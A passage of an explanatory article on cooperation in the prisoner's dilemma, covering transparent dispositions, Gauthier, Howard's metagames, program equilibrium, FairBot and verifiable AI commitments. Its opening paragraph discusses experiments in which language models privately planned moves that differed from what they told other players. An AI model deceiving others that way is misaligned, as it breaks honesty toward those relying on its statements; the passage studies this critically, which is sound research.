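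The design of *When Agents Lie* may have encouraged lying in other ways. The planning prompt asked separately what the model would do and what it would say, and stressed that the plan was private, which made it obvious that the two could differ. The prompts also listed past rounds without mentioning future ones, so a model could easily have treated each round as the last. The model wrote its private plans on request, and they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

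Describing the same payoffs differently can also change the effect of messages. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, messages made moves significantly less consistent in five of 96 comparisons. All five involved Falcon or Gemma playing games described as social or team situations, and none involved a prisoner's dilemma.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from the stag hunt. In the version without liars, every player saw all four words, and the group caught the stag in 77% of rounds. In a variant where the players saw just as much but the prompt omitted the number of players, the group caught it in every round.

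El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages the players could see. When players saw only their two neighbours' messages and were told so, the group succeeded in 5% of rounds. When they weren't told about the restriction, the group succeeded in every round. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because players knew messages were hidden, rather than because they had less information. But the players who were told about the restriction were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and were asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question could have discouraged cooperation by itself. The other prompt also omitted the number of players and the past moves of players whose messages were hidden, so the two conditions differed in several ways.

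## Players who can see each other's dispositions

A player can break a promise because others hear only the announcement, not the intention behind it. The philosopher David Gauthier calls players transparent if their intentions are completely visible to others. Nobody is that open, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often predict each other well enough to be at least "translucent", and firms or countries that must deliberate in public may be even easier to read. A transparent player's move can depend on the other's intention, which may in turn depend on the first player's.

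This circularity causes trouble even before considering what it would be rational to do. Suppose Row's rule is to copy Column, and Column's rule is to do the opposite of Row. No pair of moves fits both rules, because Row's rule requires the moves to match and Column's requires them to differ. If both players copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the rules don't determine which occurs.

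### Howard's hierarchy of conditional strategies

Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided circularity by arranging them in levels. A rule can refer only to the other player's strategies at the level below, so no two rules depend on each other.

The ordinary game can be changed so that Column's move depends on Row's. Column then needs a rule that gives a reply to each of Row's two moves, and there are 2² = 4 such rules.

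| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy Row | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

This is the situation of Hume's farmers. Defecting no longer dominates for Row, because if Column copies Row's move, Row earns 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The game still ends in mutual defection, because "always defect" earns Column at least as much as any other rule, whichever move Row makes. If Column copied and Row therefore cooperated, Column could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to a rule that defects when Row cooperates.

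If Row's move can depend on Column's rule, Row's strategy must name a move against each of the four rules, which makes 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Row's strategy and Column's rule determine Row's move, and Column's rule then determines Column's response. The contradiction between copying and doing the opposite cannot occur, because Row's strategy names a definite move against a player who does the opposite, and Column then makes the other move.

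One of the 16 strategies is to cooperate with a copier and defect against the other three rules.

| Column's rule | Row's move | Column's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Copy Row | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |

Column does best by copying. Against a copier, Row earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row has no reason to change either. This is a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Howard found that such an equilibrium also exists when the players swap roles, and at every higher level. (The levels soon become unwieldy. If Column's move could depend on which of the 16 strategies Row had chosen, Column would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strategies.)

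Copying fails at the first level because Row's move cannot depend on whether Column copies. At the second level, Row's move can depend on this, so Column can gain by being a copier.

If neither player randomises, three of the 64 combinations of Row's strategies and Column's rules are equilibria. In one, Column always defects and Row defects against every rule. In the other two, Column copies and both players cooperate. The only difference between these two is that Row's strategy in the table would defect against an unconditional cooperator, while the alternative would cooperate. Row has some reason to prefer the strategy in the table, since none of the other 15 earns more against any of Column's four rules.

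It is less clear what an actual player should conclude from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article raises the questions of how the players would agree on a level and which of them would do the copying. In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, Nigel Howard (1976) described his solution as "descriptive, not normative". It shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it is not advice to cooperate.

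A rival argument for cooperation is that two rational players in the same position should reach the same decision, so each can expect 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. J. V. Howard (1988), a different author from Nigel Howard, reports that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport put this argument forward in 1966 without pressing it strongly, and that Rapoport later supported Nigel Howard's analysis.

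The similarity need not be perfect. If the two players make the same choice with probability s, the expected payoff is 3s given cooperation and 5 − 4s given defection, so cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7 (about 71%). Critics reply that Row's choice is evidence about Column's but does not influence it, so Row would still gain by defecting. This objection does not apply to Howard's hierarchy, where a change in one player's strategy can change the other player's move.

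### Constrained maximisation and its threshold

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the higher payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, and defects otherwise. Against Column's four rules, a constrained maximiser cooperates with the copier and the unconditional cooperator and defects on the other two, so constrained maximisation is the alternative equilibrium strategy in Howard's game.

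Gauthier wanted to show that self-interest alone gives people a reason to be moral. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition, because a player who has it gets the highest payoff practically attainable with others who share it. Second, once a player has acquired the disposition, it is also rational to act on it towards those others.

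With fully transparent players, the case for acquiring the disposition is simple. Constrained maximisers earn 3 from each other and 1 from straightforward maximisers, who earn 1 from everybody. With translucent players, it depends on how often they misread each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives one of them into cooperating. In all other encounters, both players defect. The average payoffs are then

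- r(3p + 1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q for constrained maximisers
- r(5q + 1 − q) + (1 − r) = 1 + 4rq for straightforward maximisers.

Constrained maximisers do better when 2rp is greater than (1 + 3r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.2 |
| Nearly 100% | 2 |

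If half the population is constrained, recognition must therefore be more than 2.5 times as likely as deception. Since the probability of recognition, p, cannot exceed 1, the constrained disposition loses at that share whenever deception succeeds at least 40% of the time, however reliably cooperators recognise each other. If only one player in ten is constrained, this threshold falls to about 15%.

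Real strangers seem to fall short of this. In the experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people expected cooperation from about 60% of those who went on to defect. Even if cooperators had always recognised each other, p/q would have been only about 1.7, which is too low at any share.

People who expect cooperation may also not be reading the other player's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Orbell and Dawes let people sit out a prisoner's dilemma. Those inclined to cooperate did better when they had this option, and under some conditions they did better than those inclined to defect. Orbell and Dawes concluded that people based their expectations on their own tendencies, not on directly discerning the other player's character. Cooperators expected cooperation, so they were more willing to play, and they therefore played each other more often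 even without seeing each other's dispositions.

The formula also leaves out encounters in which only one of two constrained maximisers trusts the other. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) corrects the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, the correction strengthens Gauthier's case. In the earlier example of calm and nervous faces, honest players cooperated with each other 81% of the time and defectors fooled them 30% of the time. The formula would require more than 42% of the population to be honest, but the full calculation required only about 30%. The requirement is lower because two honest players average 2.5 when only one of them cooperates, rather than the 1 that the formula assumes.

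Franssen's main criticism is harder to answer. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor joining a population whose members follow fixed rules and make no rational choices. The value of r is fixed for that newcomer, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on all their choices, and each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.3, and two players choose their dispositions. Two constrained maximisers average 2.8 each, and two straightforward maximisers get 1 each. In a mixed pair, the constrained player averages 0.7 and the other 2.2. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Being constrained is the better choice only if a player thinks the probability that the other will be constrained is above one third. Translucency can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a good equilibrium, in which both players are constrained,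 but the bad equilibrium, in which both are straightforward, remains.

### Danielson's two programs

Peter Danielson treated the question as a design problem in *Artificial Morality* (1992). The players are computer programs that compete in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and similar games, and the moral programs do better than the amoral ones. A program may read and run its opponent, and Danielson does not restrict it to one of Howard's levels.

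The circularity then causes a practical problem, since two programs that each work out the other's move before choosing their own can run forever without choosing a move. A good program must finish against many different opponents, including copies of itself, and also score well. Unconditional defectors finish quickly but score only 1 against their copies, and unconditional cooperators score 0 against any program that exploits them.

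Danielson wrote one program that approximates constrained maximisation and another that approximates a stricter rule, reciprocal cooperation. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would both cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection. It therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, which would cooperate either way. Row used reciprocal cooperation in Howard's equilibrium above.

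Neither rule is easy to turn into a program. Suppose a program predicts how its opponent would respond to cooperation and defection by running it against an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Two constrained maximisers built this way cooperate, since each finds that the other cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but two reciprocal cooperators defect, since each finds that the other defects against them. Worse, the constrained maximiser would defect against the reciprocal cooperator, which would cooperate with it. Danielson's approximations do better. Both programs cooperate with their own copies and with each other, though against some opponents they still never reach a move.

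The table gives the payoff of the program named on the left.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two conditional programs differ only in the first column. A constrained maximiser cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and gets 3, while a reciprocal cooperator exploits it and gets 5. Exploiting a harmless player is odd behaviour for a moral program, and Danielson follows his chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one titled "A Moral Monster?"

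In a population, however, reciprocal cooperators' harshness towards unconditional cooperators protects cooperation. Among constrained maximisers, unconditional cooperators earn 3 like everyone else, so their share can drift upwards. Once it passes one half, a lone defector averages more than 3 and can invade. Among reciprocal cooperators, unconditional cooperators earn nothing and die out. In Song and colleagues' simulations of signalling, cooperation collapsed because nothing similar stopped unconditional cooperators from spreading.

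Reciprocal cooperators can also displace constrained maximisers, but only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. If unconditional cooperators make up a share u of the population and constrained maximisers the rest, a new reciprocal cooperator averages 3 + 2u while everyone else averages 3. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, reciprocal cooperators and constrained maximisers earn the same. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, criticised Gauthier for defending a single cooperative strategy and neglecting this competition with less "nice" ones.

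### Whether a disposition survives the moment of choice

The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) rejects both Gauthier's and Frank's proposals as examples of what game theorists call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He disputes that people can reliably show their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions or in any other way. Charles Darwin considered the idea at length in his book on the expression of the emotions and, according to Binmore, rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do.

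The deeper objection concerns timing, and it would remain even if players could read each other's dispositions more accurately. Two constrained maximisers who have recognised each other must still choose their moves afterwards, in private.

1. Each has already formed a view of the other, and nothing that either does now can alter it.
2. Defecting earns more whatever the other does.
3. A player who wants the higher payoff and is free to reconsider will therefore drop the disposition and defect.
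4. Anyone who can truly see this player's intentions can see that as well, and will defect from the start.

On this view, rational players who were perfectly transparent to each other would each see only a defector. The same objection applies to the strategies in Howard's hierarchy if they are only intentions, since a player who intends to copy can still decide not to.

Gauthier answers with the second step of his argument, which is that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* states the conclusion that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing the action with the highest payoff. The player judges the disposition in advance, when others can still respond to it, and does not reconsider it later.

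Derek Parfit thought that a useful disposition could lead to plainly irrational acts. In an example from Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, two transparent people live on a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller and plans to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If acting on a rational disposition is always rational, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his principle.

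The coconut example is a good reason to reject the general principle, but it is less damaging to the case of two constrained maximisers who have recognised each other. The threat-ignorer ends up worse off than if he had never acquired his disposition, whereas the constrained maximisers each get 3 instead of the 1 that straightforward maximisers would have got. Either could still get 5 by defecting at the last moment, though, so even a principle that gave the right answer in the coconut example would have to explain why a player should pass up the extra 2.

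Danielson's approach doesn't need such an explanation. He considers a choice between agents to build, where an agent's conditional strategy is the algorithm that produces its move. J. V. Howard had discussed the problem this way earlier. A designer who picks a reciprocal cooperator earns at least as much against each of the four programs in the table as one who picks any of the others. The dominance argument does not apply to this choice, because the opponent's move depends on which program the designer picks.

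This reply accepts Binmore's point about free choice but changes the game. The players are now the designers, who can bind themselves in a way the prisoners cannot. The reply works only if the algorithm that others inspect is the one that makes the move, and if the designer cannot replace it after the inspection. Whether a given player meets these conditions is a question of fact. A person with a strong conscience may come close, but a company whose directors can change its published rules overnight does not.

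Reciprocal cooperation can be worthwhile even if players don't always follow their visible algorithms. Suppose a reciprocal cooperator's partner follows its algorithm with probability k and otherwise defects. The reciprocal cooperator gets 3 when the partner cooperates and 0 when it defects, for an average of 3k. Mutual defection yields 1, so cooperating is better than mutual defection if k is above one third. But a partner who can override the algorithm at will and cares only about its own payoff will always defect, which makes k zero.

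## Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

In an open-source game, the program that others inspect is by definition the one that makes the move, which is the condition Danielson's designers needed. Each player submits a program and cannot reconsider afterwards. Each program then receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the two moves earn the usual payoffs.

Duclaux and colleagues set this out formally. Let Σ be the set of programs that players may submit, and write run(a‖b) for the move that program a outputs when it receives the text of program b. If Row submits a and Column submits b, Row plays run(a‖b) and Column plays run(b‖a). Write U₁(a, b) and U₂(a, b) for the resulting payoffs to Row and Column. The pair (a, b) is a program equilibrium if

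- U₁(a, b) ≥ U₁(a′, b) for every program a′ in Σ
- U₂(a, b) ≥ U₂(a, b′) for every program b′ in Σ.

It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of moves. Every program in Σ must stop and output a move whatever program it receives. Σ must also include two programs that ignore their input, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

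Because the programs respond to each other's texts, they avoid the contradiction that arises when one player copies the other and the other does the opposite. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both promises. But if each promise refers to the price printed in the other's advertisement, both shops sell at $450. This approach doesn't need Nigel Howard's endless series of levels.

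### The copy test

The simplest cooperative program compares two texts:

```
if other_text == my_text:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose Column submits this program. Row can submit infinitely many others, but only three things can happen.

| Row submits | Column's move | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperate | 3 |
| A different program that defects against Column's | Defect | 1 |
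| A different program that cooperates with Column's | Defect | 0 |

If Column submits the program, Row earns 3 by submitting an exact copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. The same is true with the roles reversed, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium and both players cooperate.

The program needs access to its own text. A computer that holds both programs' files can supply it. Otherwise the program has to reconstruct the text by a technique called quining, in which it stores a template of the text with one gap and fills the gap with the template itself. It can't simply store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program.

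Mimics defeated the secret handshake by copying the signal and then defecting. Here the signal is the entire program, including the line that chooses the move. A program that defects against its own copies must have a different text from one that cooperates with them, so it fails the test.

Like Robson's handshakers, programs that use the copy test can invade a population of defectors, but mimics cannot then invade them. Once everyone uses the same text, each player earns 3 and a rare newcomer with any other text earns at most 1.

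A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself also shuts out newcomers that would be just as cooperative. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Suppose mutual cooperation earns 3 points and mutual defection earns 1. If 60% of players use one version and 40% use another, the larger group averages 2.2 points and the smaller 1.8, so the larger group displaces the smaller even though players in both groups want to cooperate.

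### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) reproduces it in one line. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard presented a program that recognises itself in the same way. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept, though McAfee's program came four years earlier.

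Binmore had also imagined players as idealised computers that exchange numbers encoding their programs before a game. According to Barasz and colleagues, he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) also includes Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) in the literature on programs that respond to each other's code.

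Tennenholtz (2004) named and formally defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, and extended it to games with any number of players. The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its main example, two people share a computer, and each decides whether to open their private disk space to the public. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed.

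Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. They output a probability of cooperating instead of a definite move. A player who submits a faulty program gets a lower payoff than any in the original game, so nobody can gain by submitting one. In Tennenholtz's view, such programs give a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate", an idea that Nigel Howard and Danielson had approached in other ways.

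### The payoffs that programs can reach

Tennenholtz's general theorem uses two conditions to identify the payoffs that players can earn in some program equilibrium. The payoffs must be feasible, which here means that the players could produce them by each randomising independently between their moves. They must also be individually rational, which means that each player gets at least what their best reply would earn if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must get at least 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect and the best reply to that earns 1.

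Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games that circulated before anyone published it. The proof for two players extends the copy test:

1. Choose a feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the punishment payoff, and the probabilities of cooperating that produce it.
2. Write one program that contains both players' probabilities and both punishments. The program can tell whether it is playing for Row or for Column.
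3. If the other player's text is the same, the program plays its own side's part of the plan. If it differs, the program carries out the punishment.
4. A player who submits anything else gets at most the punishment payoff, which is no better than the planned one.

No equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma can give a player less than 1, because a program that always defects guarantees that much.

Visible programs can sustain exploitation as well as equal cooperation. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, so that Row averages 1.5 and Column 4. If a program follows this plan when the texts match and defects when they don't, it is an equilibrium for both players to submit it, because either would get at most 1 by submitting something else. Column could cooperate only a third of the time, which would give Column about 4.33 and leave Row with exactly 1.

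### Conditional commitments and joint lotteries

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with the broader idea of a commitment device, which selects a player's move according to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, or choose a move without a lawyer. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive. If these are the only options and the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does.

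The copy test has no similar guarantee when players can submit any program. If the opponent submits an odd program that cooperates only with unconditional defectors, defecting unconditionally earns 5, while the copy test earns 1.

The commitments are voluntary, so a player can decline to use a device and make an ordinary private move instead. The other player's device can't detect that move, but it can detect that the player declined and respond by defecting. Cooperation is therefore possible without forcing anyone to reveal a strategy.

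The folk theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove for two-player games also covers payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. In their game of "fight or relinquish", each player gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0.

If each player independently fights with probability f, each gets an average payoff of 2f² + 10f(1 − f). The best value of f is 5/8, which gives each player 3.125. A shared coin toss to decide who fights would give each an average of 5.

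The players can make a fair random choice without a third party. Each player's device specifies a plan, a fallback move, and a number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the players add their numbers and discard the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Row fights if the result is below 0.5, and otherwise Column does. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other can't influence the odds. If the plans differ, both play their fallback move, which is to fight, so a player who departs from the agreed plan gets at most 2.

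Each player must choose a number without knowing the other's. For a simpler version of this lottery, Kalai and colleagues suggest using sealed envelopes or a method from cryptography in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell which, but the player who built the number can later prove it by revealing the factors. The outcome then depends on whether both players used the same number of primes.

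In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players can reach the same payoffs by randomising independently as they can with a joint lottery. Taking turns to exploit each other would average 2.5 per player, less than the 3 from cooperating. A lottery would help if the temptation payoff, here 5, were above 6.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends this line of work to programs with loops and reduces players' payoffs the longer their programs run. A player whose program never finishes gets nothing, so running forever is not a useful way to avoid choosing a move.

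### Agreeing on the text

Under the copy test, any difference in text leads to defection. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, the two programs still follow the same rule, but both players get 1 instead of 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two programmers each choose at random among ten equally natural ways to write the program, their programs match one time in ten, and each player gets 1.2 on average.

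A program could instead cooperate with any program whose text is on a list. The programmer would have to check that every program on the list cooperates in return, and Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the relevant reasoning to the programmer. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies, but someone must still define what counts as similar. Programs that examine what the other program will do, rather than whether its text matches, can cooperate despite many differences in their text.

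Players can solve the problem of matching texts by talking before they submit their programs. "I will submit this file" is a much better message than "I will cooperate". If the listener believes it and submits the same file, the speaker earns 3 by submitting that file too and at most 1 by submitting anything else, because the listener's file defects against any other program. A speaker who plans to defect therefore gains nothing from being believed. Talk alone couldn't help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it can help players choose between program equilibria.

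Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves are less reliable when players disagree about which equilibrium they want. Suppose both players get 3 if they both submit one program, while Row gets 1.5 and Column gets 4 if they both submit another. Each program defects when the other player's program has different text, so if each player submits the program they prefer, both defect.

| | Column submits the equal file | Column submits the unequal file |
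|---|---|---|
| **Row submits the equal file** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits the unequal file** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

Matching on either file is an equilibrium. Column would like to insist on the second. If Row believes Column won't give way, Row does better to accept that file and get 1.5 than to refuse and get 1. But Row may insist on the first file for the same reason, and then both get 1.

The folk theorems have a serious gap as predictions because they establish only that an outcome can be stable. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* notes that earlier work concentrated on equilibria and paid little attention to what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a property sale in which the buyer and seller each sign one of many possible contracts, and the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one.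 They think this is fairly likely if the two can talk, and hard to imagine if they can't.

### What makes displayed code binding

In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer reads and runs both programs. If the players instead run their own programs at home and send each other copies, the copies are cheap talk, because a player can send the cooperative program, run one that defects, and earn 5 against anyone who trusts the copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton identify this as an obstacle to using program equilibrium in practice, since players need a way to show that the code they have shared governs their behaviour.

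The guarantee that each player runs the program it shows doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a check has probability c of exposing a substituted program before the other player's move is final, and the other player defects if it does. A player who substitutes a program that defects then averages 5(1 − c) + c = 5 − 4c, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when c is above one half.

One possible guarantee is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, which is a record that many computers maintain together. These computers run the program independently and reject results that don't follow from its code, so its author can't secretly run something else. On Ethereum, a blockchain widely used for smart contracts, one contract can read a fingerprint of another's code. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the code does, so a contract can recognize a copy of itself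 by comparing fingerprints.

The guarantee covers only what the contract can do by itself, such as transferring a deposit. The contract can't make a petrol station keep its prices high. Some contracts also let their owners replace the code later, so a player who relies on one first has to check that its code can't be replaced.

If the players publish their contracts in turn, the second can copy the first's file, so they no longer need to guess the same text, but the first player gets to set the terms. If Row publishes the equal file first, Column can copy it and earn 3. If Column instead goes first with the unequal file, Row's best reply is to copy it and accept 1.5. Column could offer Row only slightly more than 1.

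Hardware attestation could provide a similar guarantee for a program on a single machine. A processor computes a fingerprint of the program in a protected area of its memory and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. Other players can check the signature to learn which program the machine has loaded, without trusting the machine's owner.

The players have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, but researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors. Attestation also doesn't stop an owner from running the certified program, ignoring its answer and defecting. The players would need a further rule, for example that a move counts only if the certified program has signed it.

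Older institutions can also let people make binding commitments. Kalai and colleagues mention legal contracts, price guarantees in newspapers, and agents with irreversible instructions. Their example of a property sale relies on a court to enforce the signed contract, much as Tennenholtz's game relies on the computer to run the submitted program.

### Programs that disclose private information

So far, each player has known the other's payoffs, but a player can also know something relevant that the other doesn't. Players can convey such information through their choice of visible program. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure that is equally likely to be buried in any of three places. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is buried where they live. They can't talk, and they must both turn up at the right place to dig.

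Without visible devices, the players can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. With visible devices, if the treasure is at a player's home, that player uses a "stubborn" device, which stays there. Otherwise the player uses a "flexible" device, which goes to the other player's home if it meets a stubborn device and to the third place if it meets another flexible one. The players then always find the treasure.

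DiGiovanni and Clifton consider cases in which a player's private information could be used against it if disclosed. In their main example, adapted from work on the causes of war, Country 1 offers to divide a territory with Country 2, which can accept or fight. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

This can lead to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, so the strong one accepts 0.7 or more of the territory and the weak one 0.3 or more. If Country 1 considers both equally likely, offering 0.7 leaves it with 0.3. Offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if Country 2 is weak and an expected 0.1 from war if Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.4. Country 1 therefore makes the lower offer, and a strong Country 2 fights. Both countries would have done better than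 fighting with any division that gave Country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9.

Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Without an inspection, Country 1 doesn't know where the weak point is and considers it too risky to guess. Country 2 may therefore prefer to keep its strength secret, even at the risk of war.

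Conditional disclosure removes this difficulty. Country 2 submits a program that reveals the information only if Country 1's program will offer the agreed division and leave the weak point alone. In general, each program checks whether the other players submitted the expected programs. If they did, it discloses its player's information and plays its part of the agreed plan. If another player submitted something else, it punishes that player and tells them nothing, because a player who knew the others' private information might find a better reply to the punishment.

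DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs. Françoise Forges had already proved one for players with private information in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), but it covers only outcomes in which nobody would gain by misreporting what they know. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need that restriction because players in their model cannot disclose false information. In their model, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player, based on what they know, expects at least as much from it as they could expect under punishment.

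The basic version still relies on recognising particular devices, so it is as sensitive to small differences as the copy test. A more flexible version responds to what the other programs would do, but there is a small chance that a deviator can exploit it.

Sharing source code may also reveal a player's private information before its program has agreed to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the player's strategy separately from the private data, so that others can inspect the strategy without seeing the data. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the moves and disclosures that their programs allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

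The players would then have to trust the box, so this protocol needs its own guarantee. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that, at the time of writing, neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and power to commit. They also warn that an AI agent's commitments may be implicit in a neural network's many numerical settings. Agents from different developers may then be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated in advance.

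## Programs that prove or simulate what the other will do

Two programs that compare texts defect against each other if one of them contains an extra comment. A program could instead work out what its opponent will do and cooperate if the opponent will cooperate. It can look for a mathematical proof about the opponent's move or run the opponent's code. If the opponent does the same, either method runs into the circularity that sometimes kept Danielson's programs from choosing a move.

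### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues call the simplest proof-based program FairBot:

```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because numbers can encode a program's text and every step of running it. Numbers can also encode proofs, so "there is a proof of P" is a statement about numbers, which logicians write as □P.

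FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, so if the axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit it and it never gets 0. A player facing FairBot earns 3 by submitting a program that provably cooperates with it and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other.

If two programs each cooperate only when they find a proof that the other will, they cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result isn't obvious, because neither program has an instruction to go first.

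Löb's theorem concerns the conditional "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". Whenever the axioms prove this conditional for some statement P, they also prove P itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "the axioms prove",

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Consistent axioms cannot prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" for every P, even though anyone who trusts the axioms will believe it. If the axioms proved "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", they would also prove that 1 = 2.

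To apply the theorem, write A for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Both facts follow from the code, so the axioms prove them.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. If there is a proof of "A and B", then both A and B are true.
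3. Step 2 is the conditional in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P. The axioms therefore prove "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. A proof that both will defect would guarantee defection only if there were no proof that both will cooperate. The axioms can't rule out a proof of cooperation, because inconsistent axioms would prove both statements and the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

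The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain that the argument seems to need, in which one FairBot proves that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on. As Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) summarise in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, the proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs cooperate". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.

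1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. Anyone who has it can also prove that it exists, and can then use Ψ to prove that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, they do cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both cooperate.
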